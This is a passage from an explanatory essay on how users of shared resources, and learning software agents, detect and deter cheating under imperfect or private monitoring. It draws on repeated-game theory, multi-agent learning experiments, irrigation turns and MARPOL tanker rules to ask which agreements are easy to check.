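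The bigger limitation, as Tarui and colleagues acknowledge, is the assumption that the stock grows without random variation, and they leave a version with random growth to later work. If a cold winter could also reduce the stock, the same rule would sometimes have innocent users destroy nine-tenths of their remaining fish. The temporary punishments on the lake did little enough harm that agents could impose them by mistake now and then. A fishery where damage persists would presumably need gentler responses, or much more evidence before anyone acts.

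### Learning agents on a divided lake

The strategies so far require someone to work out the right threshold and punishment in advance. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, had computer programs learn how to fish and then gave them a simple rule for when to cooperate. An agent following the rule keeps track of its own average reward. While that average is above a threshold T, it cooperates, and otherwise it acts selfishly. The threshold is

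**T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD,**

where ρ_CC is the agent's long-run average reward if both agents cooperate and ρ_CD is its average if it cooperates and the other does not. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is.

In the earlier two-agent example, ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so α = 0.05 gives T = 2.85. If the partner cheats in fewer than one season in twenty, the agent's average stays above 2.85 and the agent does not respond. In this example, α is the share of seasons in which the agent tolerates cheating. A smaller α leaves less room for exploitation, but it makes bad luck more likely to push the average below T when the partner is honest.

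An agent's own reward is strictly a private signal. The rule still works because it never requires both agents to punish in the same season. A partner that has cheated can also regain the agent's cooperation sooner by giving it more than the agreement requires, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

The rule has two proven long-run properties. If the partner always cooperates, both agents earn the full cooperative average. If the partner's behavior keeps the agent's average below T, the partner earns no more than it would if both acted selfishly. The proof assumes that average rewards eventually settle at a rate that does not depend on where the game began. A lake that users could fish to extinction would violate this assumption, because the rewards would not recover even if users later changed their behavior.

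Their test game, Fishery, avoids that difficulty. The lake is a 5-by-10 grid, and each agent can see and move only within its own half. Young fish appear at random on either side and swim across to the other, maturing on the way. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature fish 3. Cooperating means letting young fish go so that the other agent can catch them when they are worth more, and neither agent can see whether its partner is doing so. New fish keep appearing regardless of the catch, so taking young fish wastes value but doesn't deplete the stock.

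Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents in two ways. Some learned to maximise their own points and ended up catching everything. Others learned to maximise the pair's combined points and left the young fish alone. The conditional agent switches between these two ways of fishing. Because a game has a limited length, the agent needs a threshold that allows for chance. To set it, they simulated games between two cooperators and took the total that the lowest-scoring tenth failed to reach. They moved this figure 5% of the way towards the average total of a cooperator facing a selfish partner.

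Most simulated cooperators stayed above the resulting line, while most exploited agents soon fell below it. In games against partners with fixed behaviour, conditional agents kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped selfish partners from taking full advantage of them. In a tournament of 1,000-step games against opponents they had not trained with, they did well with each other and made cooperation rewarding for their partners. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to share a resource from its own returns alone, at least when breaches harm it a little at a time and fish keep arriving.

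The rule fails when the harm is rare but large. Peysakhovich and Lerer showed this in a version of the video game Pong. In the standard version, a player that scores gains 1 point and its opponent loses 2, so the pair does best if neither scores. In the risky version, the opponent loses 20 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so the average harm is the same. They compared their rule with one from their earlier work that tracks the partner's moves and estimates the average harm each will do.

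| Game and rule | Score against itself | Against a selfish player, compared with playing selfishly | What the partner gains by cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, judging by results | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Standard, judging by moves | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky, judging by results | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky, judging by moves | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the risky game, a selfish partner earned 5.7 points more than a cooperative one against the agent that judged by results. After a partner has scored ten times, there is still a 35% chance that the agent has lost nothing and its average shows no sign of trouble. By the time the agent suffers a large loss, much of a 1,000-step game may be over. Watching the partner's moves solves the problem in Pong, where both players see the whole screen, but fishers who see only the stock cannot watch each other. If a type of net usually does no damage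 but occasionally ruins a spawning ground, someone may use it for years while the count looks normal.

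## When each party sees something different

Two agents who watch the same fish count start and stop punishing together. Suppose instead that nobody publishes a count, and each agent judges the other by its own evidence, such as how many fish it catches in an hour or whether it sees the other's boat after dark. Each agent now has a private alarm, which the other cannot see. It goes off with probability p = 0.5 if the other cheated and f = 0.1 if the other complied.

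Economists encountered this problem in markets where firms cut prices secretly. Each firm sees only its own sales, and its rivals don't know what it has noticed. In *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Kandori (2001) attributes the mathematical difficulty of such games to the players' lack of shared information.

### One alarm, two histories

Suppose both agents keep the two-season rule that worked with the shared count, except that each now starts its two seasons of free fishing after its own alarm. Both comply in season 1, but bad luck sets off A's alarm.

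| Season | A | B | Earnings (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | complies, gets a false alarm | complies, notices nothing | 3, 3 |
| 2 | fishes freely | complies, gets an alarm | 4, 0 |
| 3 | fishes freely | fishes freely | 1, 1 |
| 4 | complies, gets an alarm | fishes freely | 0, 4 |
| 5 | fishes freely | complies, gets an alarm | 4, 0 |

Season 5 repeats season 2, so the cycle can go on as long as the alarms keep working, and each agent averages 1.67 a season instead of 3. Both have followed the rule throughout, but B saw A break the agreement in season 2 for no apparent reason, and A saw B still overfishing in season 4, when the penalty should have been over. A real sequence would be less regular, since each alarm misses half of all breaches, but B would miss both of A's punishment seasons only one time in four.

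Such mismatches would be common. If the two alarms are independent, at least one agent gets a false alarm in 19% of the seasons in which both comply, while both get one in only 1%.

A might therefore prefer to ignore its alarm, which causes a worse problem. If the agreement is working, A expects B to comply, so A puts the alarm down to bad luck. A also learns nothing from the alarm about B's evidence, so there is still a 90% chance that B noticed nothing and will hold back next season. A's prospects are the same as without the alarm, so if complying was clearly the better choice before, it still is. B can work out that A will not respond to an alarm, so B can cheat without retaliation, and the agreement fails.

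Wolitzky credits a general version of this argument to a 1991 paper by Hitoshi Matsushima. Better evidence doesn't help as long as some error remains. Even if only one compliant season in a thousand produced a false alarm, A would still blame chance, because under a working agreement the probability that B cheated is zero. The argument doesn't apply when the count is shared, because A then knows that B has seen the same alarm and is about to fish freely.

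The difficulty therefore depends more on how closely the signals agree than on how accurate they are. Suppose both agents read the same gauge and occasionally misread it. An agent with a low reading can then infer that the other probably has one too, so punishing makes sense again. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, show that players with nearly identical signals can always coordinate if their behaviour depends only on the last L signals, for some fixed L. Once their readings have agreed for L seasons in a row, they are coordinated again, whatever happened earlier. A rule of permanent collapse has no such limit on memory, so one misreading can end their coordination for good.

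### Cooperation without shared evidence

One of the two remedies Wolitzky describes for when agents receive different signals is for them to cheat at random occasionally, so that an alarm is informative. Each agent must randomise to justify the other's randomising, and the calculations quickly become delicate.

The other remedy is to make each agent indifferent between complying and cheating, whatever it believes about what the other has seen. On the lake, each agent is in either a cooperative state, where it complies, or a punishing state, where it fishes freely. After an alarm, a cooperative agent becomes punishing with probability x. After a season without an alarm, a punishing agent becomes cooperative, also with probability x.

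Let D be how much more A can expect to earn in total when B is in the cooperative state than when B is in the punishing state. Cheating gains A 1 this season, whichever state B is in, and lowers the chance that B will be cooperative next season by x(p − f). A is indifferent if

δx(p − f)D = 1.

The payoffs also determine D. An agent that always cheats earns 3 above the collapse level against a cooperative partner and nothing against a punishing one. Comparing its prospects in the two cases gives (1 − δ)D = 3 − 1/(p − f). Since x is a probability and can't exceed 1, the arrangement works only if

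**δ ≥ 1/(3(p − f)).**

With perfect observation, the minimum δ is the familiar 1/3. With private alarms at p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, it is 0.83, compared with 0.59 when the agents share one alarm of the same quality. Agents who are patient enough earn no less with private alarms. At δ = 0.9, they switch states with a probability of about 56%, and each averages 2.75 a season, as much as they could earn by drawing lots after a shared alarm. But if p − f is 1/3 or less, no amount of patience is enough. The noisy fish count caught 13% of breaches with 5% false alarms, so its p − f is only 0.08.

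It is unclear whether anyone would behave like this. An agent that believes its partner complied has to respond to an alarm it knows is meaningless, and it does so only because it is indifferent between its actions. Wolitzky points out that small, temporary preferences should determine its choice instead. For example, a fisher with a sore back would stay ashore whatever the alarm showed.

Weak signals are less of an obstacle if players judge each other on signals collected over a long period. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, illustrates this with a player who sees a good signal on 60% of days if the partner cooperates and on 30% if not. One day reveals little, but over a year the player can expect about 219 good days if the partner cooperates and 110 if not. The partner must not learn the running count, however. If the partner's own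 signals suggest that the player has already seen 250 good days, the partner can expect to pass the year's review even if it cheats for the remaining days.

When players see different things, Sugaya has them announce, after each round of review, what they will do in the next. A player that announces the wrong action, given what the other has seen, is penalized, and the other adjusts its own play so that the announced action becomes the best one to take. The theorem requires that every player have at least one other player whose signals can statistically distinguish the first player's actions.

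Sugaya (2022) shows in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that the folk theorem holds for almost all two-player games with private signals, even if the players can't communicate or use a public lottery, provided that each player's signal can take enough different values. Private signals therefore don't rule out cooperation between patient players. But strategies that require a year of bookkeeping would be hard for fishers to follow or even to agree on.

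### Why tell the truth?

Agents could restore a shared history by telling each other what they had seen. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, prove folk theorems for players who voluntarily report their observations. But the players need a reason to report truthfully, and Sugaya notes that no precise evidence can expose a lie when only the liar saw the signal.

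On the lake, an agent's reason to lie depends on what happens after a report. If any reported alarm makes both agents fish freely, an agent that gets an alarm loses by reporting it and will keep quiet. If the accused must pay the accuser 2.5, the smallest fine that deters cheating when p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the accuser gains 2.5 from every report and will report an alarm every season, whether or not it got one. The agents can remove both temptations by destroying the fine instead of giving it to the accuser, who then gains nothing by hiding or inventing an alarm. Each agent then loses 0.25 a season to fines for false alarms.

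A third fisher, C, could keep this money in the group by reporting on A, with A paying any fine to B. C has no stake in the outcome unless B shares the fine with C. But without a stake, C also has no reason to look carefully before reporting.

Cartels have relied on such reports. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) describe a cartel of lysine producers, who sold to industrial buyers at privately negotiated prices. The producers could not observe each other's prices or sales, so the cartel gave each firm a quota (in 1992, 73,500 tons worldwide for Ajinomoto and 48,000 for Archer Daniels Midland) and compared it with the sales the firm reported. A firm that had sold more than its quota had a reason to underreport.

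### From two users to many

In a large group, a signal that all the users share may contain too little information. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) reports a theorem by Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya about N players who receive a signal of K binary digits each period (K = 1 for a simple alarm) and whose conduct shows up with some random error. If (1 − δ)N/K is very large, the players can do little better than they would by ignoring the future.

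A spot check shows why. Suppose N fishers each face the lake's payoffs. Each season they inspect one member at random, without error, and permanently exclude anyone they catch cheating. They catch a given cheater with probability 1/N, so the earlier formula requires δ ≥ N/(N + 2). The threshold is 0.83 for ten fishers, 0.98 for a hundred and 0.998 for a thousand. If they instead inspect a tenth of the group each season, so that the number of inspections grows in proportion to the group, 0.83 is enough at any size.

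A single count of the fish in a lake is still one number however many boats there are. Wolitzky gives pollution in a shared water source as an example of a signal with this weakness. If the group can only punish everyone alike, its members must be far more patient still, with 1 − δ shrinking almost exponentially as the group grows.

Sometimes people see clearly what their own partners do but not what anyone else does. For example, a thousand fishers might be paired at random each season on many small lakes and never learn their partners' names. Kandori showed in 1992 that people in such a setting can still cooperate if everyone complies until a partner cheats them and then cheats every later partner. The cheating spreads and eventually reaches the person who started it. Since the number of cheaters roughly doubles each season at first, cheating takes only about ten more seasons to spread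 through a population a thousand times larger. The patience needed to sustain cooperation therefore rises slowly with the size of the group.

The threat can fail because a patient fisher who has just met the first cheater may prefer to keep complying, to slow the spread. Wolitzky recounts that Glenn Ellison fixed this in 1994 by making the punishment milder, for instance with a public lottery that occasionally restarts cooperation. In a group of fixed size, Ellison's version also still works when there are rare accidental breaches.

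Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in 2020 that if each player has even a small independent chance of being someone who always cheats, average payoffs in a large anonymous population fall close to those of universal cheating, however patient everyone else is. If about ten people in a population are expected to always cheat, having eleven is almost as likely as having ten. An ordinary fisher who also cheats therefore hardly changes what the others see, and the community can't deter that fisher without punishing itself most of the time.

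Fishers who recognise each other can keep a separate agreement with each partner, but this helps little in a large group. If a thousand people are paired at random each season, two particular fishers meet about once in a thousand seasons, which is too rare to influence their choices at δ = 0.99. Fishers who remember only what their own partners did also know too little about everyone else.

### Gossip, ratings and networks

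Gossip can supply the missing information. If partners tell each other what they think of everybody else, the amount of information exchanged in each meeting grows with the population. Wolitzky reports that the folk theorem then holds again under mild conditions.

People also have to gossip honestly, and the punishment for cheating affects whether they do. When cheating leads to permanent ostracism or a permanent breakdown of cooperation, witnesses may have nothing to gain by telling others. In several models that Wolitzky surveys, temporary punishments can make truthful reporting worthwhile where permanent ones cannot.

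Online markets have had similar trouble with ratings. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, sellers tended to rate buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. A buyer who expected retaliation might stay silent about a bad sale. In 2008 eBay switched to ratings of sellers only. Reputation also weakens if people can escape a bad record by returning under a new name. Communities can respond by treating newcomers poorly at first, so that anyone who starts over is at a disadvantage.

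Many people see only their neighbours. Wolitzky modelled this in 2013 with players who choose how much to contribute and a network that determines who observes whom. The most a player will contribute equals the discounted benefit they would lose if they stopped contributing and others did the same as the news spread. Suppose three fishers work along a river and each sees only the boats next door. News of a breach by the middle fisher reaches both others after one season, while news of a breach at one end takes two seasons to reach the other end. If all three contribute equally and the discount factor δ is 0.9 per season, the middle fisher stands to lose 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 times one person's contribution, and a fisher at either end stands to lose 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 times. In general, better-connected players can sustain higher contributions. The model assumes that players learn nothing from their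 own payoffs, so it doesn't cover fishers who would also notice the stock falling.

The middle fisher could also suppress or alter the news. Many of the results Wolitzky surveys therefore require a network that stays connected when any one person is removed.

### Finding the culprit

Even an attentive community may need a plan for working out who broke the rules. Berwanger and Ramanujam (2017), in *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring*, ask when a computer could produce such a plan. The plan must give the other players common knowledge of who deviated, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The players can then act together against the deviator because each knows that the others have reached the same conclusion.

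If the players can't observe the state of the world, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can correctly determine for every game of this kind whether a plan exists. The proof constructs games in which a deviation by either of two suspects produces the same first clue. Two investigators, who each see a different part of the game, can tell the suspects apart only by steering it into a particular state. Deciding whether they can do this is a coordination problem that computer scientists already knew was undecidable. Players may still be able to find the culprit in many particular games.

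The problem becomes decidable if every player can always work out the current state, even without seeing the others' actions. Then the only hidden fact is which player deviated. There are finitely many suspects, and the players' uncertainty about them can only shrink. An algorithm can track which suspects each player still considers possible and what the players know about one another's suspicions, then search for a plan that narrows the suspects to one.

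For a fishery, the difference is between users who know the exact stock and users who have to guess it. But the model has no random events such as weather. The same actions in the same state always have the same result, so the players never have to ask whether a breach happened.

Berwanger and Ramanujam also consider a network of devices that can either beep or stay silent, where a silent device hears only whether some neighbour beeped. Any plan for such a network needs at least two witnesses to each deviation, because with only one, the other devices would have to choose between the witness's report and that of the accused device. It also needs at least two separate paths by which a report of the deviation can reach everyone else.

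### Learning agents with one witness

In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, Leung, Turrini and colleagues show how much a few witnesses can do when nobody designs the strategies in advance. They trained populations of artificial agents to play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the lake. In each round, every agent chose a partner, who couldn't refuse, and the two played once. The agents learned by trial and error both whom to choose and whether to cooperate. Each agent remembered only the last action it knew of from each of the others.

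When agents knew only what partners had done to them, cooperation failed. In the first version, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. Letting both the chooser and the chosen partner learn from the choice raised this to just over 40%. Agents stuck to partners they already knew, choosing an average of 1.5 different partners per episode (a series of rounds). They suffered when a familiar partner changed its behaviour. By the end, most agents always cheated.

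Leung and colleagues then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game. Averaged over 20 runs with 30 agents, cooperation and exploitation were about equally common until roughly episode 12,500. Cooperation then rose sharply, and after episode 17,000 more than 90% of games ended in mutual cooperation. Agents now chose 4.26 different partners on average. Most had learned tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last known action, and most of the rest always cooperated. The unconditional cooperators were reliable partners for the tit-for-tat agents, which in turn made cheating unprofitable.

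Larger populations needed more witnesses. With 50 agents, mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, and adding a second observer to each game brought it back above 90%. With one observer per game, an agent witnesses any particular other agent about once every 15 rounds on average in a population of 30, and about once every 25 rounds in a population of 50. A second observer shortens that interval to about 12 rounds. These figures fit the theory of large groups.

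The result also depended on how often the agents tried random actions while learning. When they did so more often, cooperation arrived sooner but stayed below 80%, because too many agents became unconditional cooperators and left the population open to cheats. When they did so less often, cooperation began to grow only around episode 25,000.

These agents were not sharing a resource, and Leung and colleagues leave common-pool resources to later work. An agent that can choose its partners can avoid a known cheat, but a fisher can't choose who else uses the lake. Their observers also never made mistakes, and no agent had to rely on another's word.

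*Indirect Reciprocity with Private, Noisy, and Incomplete Information* (2018), by Christian Hilbe and colleagues, simulates populations in which people help those they consider good. If one observer misjudges someone, two observers can disagree about that person. They will then also disagree about anyone who refuses to help that person, since one thinks the refusal was deserved and the other thinks it was unprovoked. Most of the norms that sustained cooperation when everyone shared the same opinions became unstable once opinions were private and sometimes wrong.

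### When seeing less helps

More information can also weaken an agreement, because a party can use it to choose the best time to cheat. Suppose B's boat is in port for repairs in half of all seasons. A would gain 2 by overfishing in those seasons and nothing in the others, and the expected penalty for overfishing is 1.2. If A can see the harbour, it overfishes whenever B's boat is in port. If it can't, it would gain only 1 on average by overfishing, so it always complies.

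Wolitzky generalizes the point with what he calls the blind game, in which only a mediator sees the signals and the players act on its private advice. Anything players can sustain with the original signals, they can also sustain in the blind game. The sealed instrument that the two agents opened every second season worked for a similar reason. But somebody still has to hold the information, and the users have to trust the mediator's instructions.

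Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018) applies the idea to collusion. Economists had generally assumed that openness helps cartels catch cheats, but some real cartels deliberately hid members' prices and sales from one another. In the paper's model, each firm is supposed to keep to its home market. Privacy can support higher profits because a firm that knows its rivals' recent prices and sales can better judge when and where to undercut them.

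Players can also benefit from privately knowing their own past actions. In their 2006 paper *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, Kandori and Ichiro Obara let players base their behaviour on those actions as well as on the public signal. According to Sugaya, this can leave every player better off than the best arrangement based on public signals alone. But it can't achieve full cooperation unless some action lets the player who takes it detect the other's cheating almost perfectly. On the lake, going out at night against the rules might be such an action, since the fisher would see whether the other boat was there too.

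## Which agreements are easy to check

The detection and false-alarm probabilities, p and f, which we have so far treated as fixed features of the lake, also depend on what the agents agree to do. Two agents who want to protect the same stock, for example, could limit each boat's catch, or they could close the spawning ground and let everyone fish freely elsewhere.

Suppose a breach of the catch limit raises an alarm one time in ten (p = 0.1), and a false alarm occurs in one season in twenty (f = 0.05). Under the rule of permanent collapse, the condition δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2p − 3f) from the earlier section requires a discount factor of at least 0.95. A boat in the closed ground is easier to spot and harder to mistake for anything else, so suppose p = 0.6 and f = 0.01. The condition then requires a discount factor of only 0.46.

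The closure might protect fewer fish than the quota, but very patient agents, who could sustain either agreement, may still do better with the closure. Under the forgiving rule, in which they draw lots after an alarm, each agent loses f/(p − f) a season to false alarms. That loss is 1.00 for the quota, half of what the agreement is worth, and about 0.02 for the closure. If a cheat gains the same 1 under both, the closure leaves the agents better off as long as full compliance with it would bring a little over half the benefit of full compliance with the quota.

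### What makes a breach visible

A breach is easier to detect if it leaves a lasting trace. A dam across a stream will still be there next month, but a net that someone hauls up before dawn leaves nothing to find. Users can look for a lasting trace whenever it suits them, and look again if they miss it. If a visitor has a 30% chance of noticing the dam, four independent visits give a 76% chance that someone notices it.

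A yes-or-no rule is also easier to check than a limit on quantity. If fishing in a bay is banned, anyone who sees a boat there with its nets out has seen a breach. If each boat may take ten tonnes a season, an observer has to measure the whole season's catch, and a reading of 10.4 tonnes could mean a breach or an inaccurate scale. If the users ignore small excesses to avoid false alarms, everyone can take a little more than they agreed to.

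An agreement is easier to check when breaking it harms someone who is there to see it. At Alanya, the fisher whose turn it is at a good site can see if someone else has taken it, and nobody has to send or pay him to look. If the same loss were spread over a hundred people elsewhere, each might lose too little to go and check.

Detecting a violation is more useful when the evidence identifies who committed it. Lobster fishers in Maine mark their buoys with their own colours, so anyone who finds a trap in the wrong place can tell whose it is. The other fishers can then respond to the owner alone and avoid the waste of punishing everyone.

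Agreements are also easier to check when there are fewer places to watch. Someone who can visit one landing place a day will see about 5% of landings if boats use twenty beaches equally, and half of them if they use two quays equally. The same effort makes detection ten times as likely, even though the fishers' conduct at sea hasn't changed.

Finally, a check is easier to accept if it reveals nothing the parties need to hide. A tracking device proves that a boat stayed out of the closed ground, but it also shows competitors where the skipper found fish. An agreement may have some of these properties and lack others. For instance, an oil slick is easy to see from the air, but the ship that left it may already be out of sight.

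### Acts, outcomes and policies

The parties can agree on what each of them does, on what results, or on how each of them decides. The US National Academies' classification of rules for offshore drilling distinguishes rules on means (acts) from rules on ends (outcomes). A rule on means may require a particular type of valve. A rule on ends may require that the crew can evacuate the rig within a set time, and leaves the operator to work out how.

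A rule about outcomes applies directly to what people care about and lets each party choose the cheapest way to comply. But outcomes can depend on luck and on several people's actions, so it is hard to tell who, if anyone, is responsible for a bad result, just as it is with a low fish count. A rule about methods, such as a ban on fine-meshed nets, takes less evidence to check, although the fish stock may fall even if everyone obeys it.

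Parties that use software agents might want an agreement about the agents' policies, which are rules for choosing an action in every situation that might arise. For example, two companies could each promise to deploy a program that fishes for the benefit of both. Observing everything a program did would still not settle whether its company had kept that promise. Suppose one program always complies, and another has a one-in-twenty chance of cheating each season. The second program has a 60% chance of complying for ten seasons in a row, and its chance of complying every season falls below 5% only after 59 seasons. If a program cheats only in a situation that has not yet come up, a clean record of any length cannot reveal this.

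In their 2020 working draft *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché study this problem for programs that learn as they go. Each program acts for a principal, a person or organisation with its own goals. The principals agree on a measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of the two programs' rewards, and each deploys a program that learns to maximise it. Policy monitoring is perfect if each program can verify, at every step, whether the other's action is the one the agreed learning algorithm would have produced. Letting the programs read each other's internal parameters is one way to get close to this.

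Clifton and Riché prove that the principals can make the agreement self-enforcing if policy monitoring is perfect. Time is divided into blocks, and in each block a program first learns and then uses what it has learned. It learns to cooperate if the other program followed the agreed algorithm throughout the previous block. Otherwise, it learns to hold down the other's reward for one block. Neither principal can then gain in the long run by deploying a different program. The proof assumes that the game's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it began, so no early mistake does permanent damage. Clifton and Riché call this assumption unrealistic and perhaps the most important shortcoming of their approach for real agents. It would fail, for example, in a fishery that can collapse permanently.

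Without perfect policy monitoring, a program has to infer its partner's policy from the partner's actions, even if it sees all of them. Clifton and Riché's programs compare two possible policies for the partner, the one that best fits its recent moves and the one it would have by now if it had been learning cooperatively. A program draws 20 moves at random from the last 200 and checks which policy makes them more likely. It makes 50 such draws, and if the cooperative policy does worse in about 95% of them, on average over the last 20 steps, it treats its partner as a defector.

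In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two programs using this test learned to cooperate with each other. When a program using the test played an ordinary program that learned to maximise its own reward, it punished that program, and both ended up defecting. In a second game, two players move around a grid and collect coins. A player gains 1 for any coin and loses 2 if the other takes a coin of the player's own colour. Two programs using the test again cooperated, picking up only coins of their own colour. Against the selfish learner, a program using the test kept its opponent's rewards down but earned very little itself.

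These results needed a good deal of tuning. One difficulty, which applies well beyond the coin game, is that several routes to a coin may be equally good for the pair. If an honest partner takes a different route from the one the test predicts, the test classifies them as a defector. Clifton and Riché dealt with this by training the programs to keep their behaviour somewhat random, so that the test did not rate any permissible route as almost impossible. People can avoid such false alarms by agreeing on one recognisable way to comply, even when others would work as well. A harbour may require everyone to land fish at the same quay for this reason, although it is less convenient.

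### Quotas, seasons, zones and gear

Fisheries allow a direct comparison of rules on how much people take and rules on how they take it. For several decades, managers used models to predict fish numbers from the current stock, and limited fishing effort and catch. Wilson, Acheson and colleagues (1994), in *Chaos, complexity and community management of fisheries*, write that this approach "has not been notably successful". They favour local rules on how, when and where people may fish.

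They think fisheries are so complex, and perhaps chaotic, that nobody can predict what next year's quota should be. (In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until forecasts are useless.) A quota could therefore fail even if every boat kept to it. The argument about monitoring does not depend on whether fisheries are chaotic.

To check a catch quota, someone has to add up everything a boat takes over a season. The crew may land part of the catch elsewhere, or throw small fish overboard to save the quota for larger ones, and the discarded fish don't appear in the landing records. A closed season is much easier to check, because a single sighting of a boat fishing on a closed day is enough to show a violation. An inspector can check a mesh-size rule by measuring the net in harbour, even weeks after its last use, although the skipper may have a second net. Checking a closed zone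 is also a yes-or-no question of whether a boat fished inside it, but somebody must be able to see the zone, and the boundary must be clear enough that a skipper can't plausibly claim to have drifted across it.

How easy an agreement is to check depends on where a breach leaves evidence and who is likely to be there. A catch quota is fairly easy to check if all the fish pass through two ports and buyers keep their own records of what they paid for. A closed zone far offshore may be harder to check.

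In *Chaos, complexity and community management of fisheries*, a reply to a paper with the same main title, Fogarty (1995) found little evidence that fish populations are chaotic. He also argued that a debate about policy tools means little without clear and reasonable objectives. This objection also applies to the argument from monitoring. A closed season that everyone observes still fails if the boats take too many fish during the rest of the year. Users need to know roughly what a rule will do for the stock before it is worth asking how easily they could check it.

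### Water shares and turns

Farmers on an irrigation canal can divide the water by quantity or by time. Suppose the canal carries 100 litres a second and five farmers agree to take a fifth each. If one takes 24 litres instead of 20, each of the others gets 19. That 5% shortfall could come from seepage, a warm day or weeds in the channel, and a farmer who suspected cheating would have to inspect four gates.

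Now suppose that the farmers instead take turns, each using the whole flow for five hours. A farmer who takes an extra 20% keeps the gate open for another hour. The overuse is as large as before, but the entire loss now falls on the next farmer, who is waiting beside the canal and can see who is causing it.

Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* describes irrigation systems in which farmers take turns using the water. The farmer whose turn is ending would like to continue, and the next would like to start early. Both are there to use the water, and each one's presence deters the other from taking extra time. Monitoring is a by-product of the farmers' interest in their own turns and takes almost no extra effort.

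Taking turns has drawbacks. A crop may need water on another farmer's day, and a farmer whose turn falls when the canal is low gets less. Dividing the water by quantity can match each field's needs more closely. The next farmer in line also can't see someone open a gate two miles upstream, which is one reason many irrigation systems with turns also employ guards.

### Oil on the water and equipment in the hull

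Oil tankers provide the clearest evidence that the form of a rule affects compliance. Until the 1950s, after delivering its cargo, a tanker would fill some of its tanks with seawater as ballast, to keep the empty ship stable, and wash out others. The water mixed with the oil left in the tanks, and the captain emptied the mixture into the sea before the next port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the residue at about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons per voyage for an average tanker. Together, tankers put a million tons or more into the sea each year.

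The treaty known as MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, attacked the practice in two ways. It limited how much oil a captain could discharge, and it required owners to fit equipment that made most of the discharges unnecessary. Segregated ballast tanks hold only water, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of seawater. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both. (The National Academies' *Oil in the Sea III* (2003) also lists a third option for some ships, which is to set aside certain cargo tanks for clean ballast.)

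Mitchell describes how each rule worked in practice:

| Rule | How a breach comes to light | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil within 50 miles of a coast or in specially protected areas | Aircraft or naval patrols | Courts of the state that detects it |
| Elsewhere, no more than 60 litres of oil per mile | Aircraft or naval patrols | Courts of the state where the ship is registered |
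| No more than 1/15,000 of cargo capacity on one ballast voyage | Inspectors where the ship loads oil find its tanks clean | Courts of either state |
| Required equipment | Inspection in any port, or while the ship is under construction | Courts of the detecting state, which can also detain the ship |

The discharge limits were strict enough. A 100,000-ton tanker was allowed to discharge at most 1/15,000 of its capacity, or less than 7 tons, so a captain who complied would keep more than 98% of the usual 400 tons out of the sea. At the limit of 60 litres a mile, discharging all 400 tons would take a voyage of over 7,000 miles.

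The limits on discharging oil at sea were hard to check. A patrol had to find the ship during the discharge or link it to the slick afterwards. Outside the coastal zones, it also had to judge whether the ship had released more than 60 litres a mile, and then leave the case to the ship's home country. The third limit could be checked by inspecting a tanker's tanks when it arrived to load. A tanker that had kept its residue on board would have oily tanks, so clean tanks were evidence that the oil had gone overboard. But only oil-exporting countries could carry out this check, and they had little obvious reason to, since the slicks might be on beaches thousands of miles away.

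Equipment meets almost every condition for an easy check. It stays in the ship for decades, it is either there or not, it belongs to one identifiable owner, and any port on the route can inspect it. Mitchell (1994) concludes in *Regime design matters* that the equipment rule produced "dramatically higher levels of compliance" than the discharge limits. Because both rules covered the same countries in the same period, and owners and operators had strong economic reasons to break both, Mitchell attributes the difference to the design of the rules. He credits greater transparency, credible sanctions and the use of existing inspection systems, which made enforcement cheaper for governments. The rule also prevented breaches instead of only deterring them, because a ship whose ballast tanks have never held oil has no oily ballast to dump.

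Based on cost alone, we would expect the opposite result. Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, whereas careful handling of the residue could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. The saving may have done little to encourage compliance because it didn't always go to the people doing the work. According to Mitchell, oil companies liked the 1/15,000 limit because it forced independent tanker owners to conserve oil that belonged to the companies.

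The comparison is hard to make fairly because compliance with an easily checked rule is also easy to measure, while nobody knows exactly how many captains broke the discharge limits at night. Fitted equipment also doesn't guarantee a clean sea, since a crew can leave a washing system unused. A 2003 OECD report cites an estimate that illegal discharges from ships' routine operations still came to more than eight times the Exxon Valdez spill every year. That figure shows how much oil the rules failed to stop, but it covers routine discharges in general, so it doesn't measure how well the tanker equipment worked.

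The equipment requirements were easier to check but harder to agree on. Most shipping states opposed them as a needless expense, and accepted them largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. Parties may therefore have to choose between an agreement that is cheap if everyone is honest and a more expensive one that doesn't rely on honesty.

Cynthia Giles ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency throughout the Obama presidency. According to the podcast Volts, she found that violations of environmental rules are widespread and that extra enforcement does surprisingly little to reduce them. She recommends designing rules so that compliance is the default.

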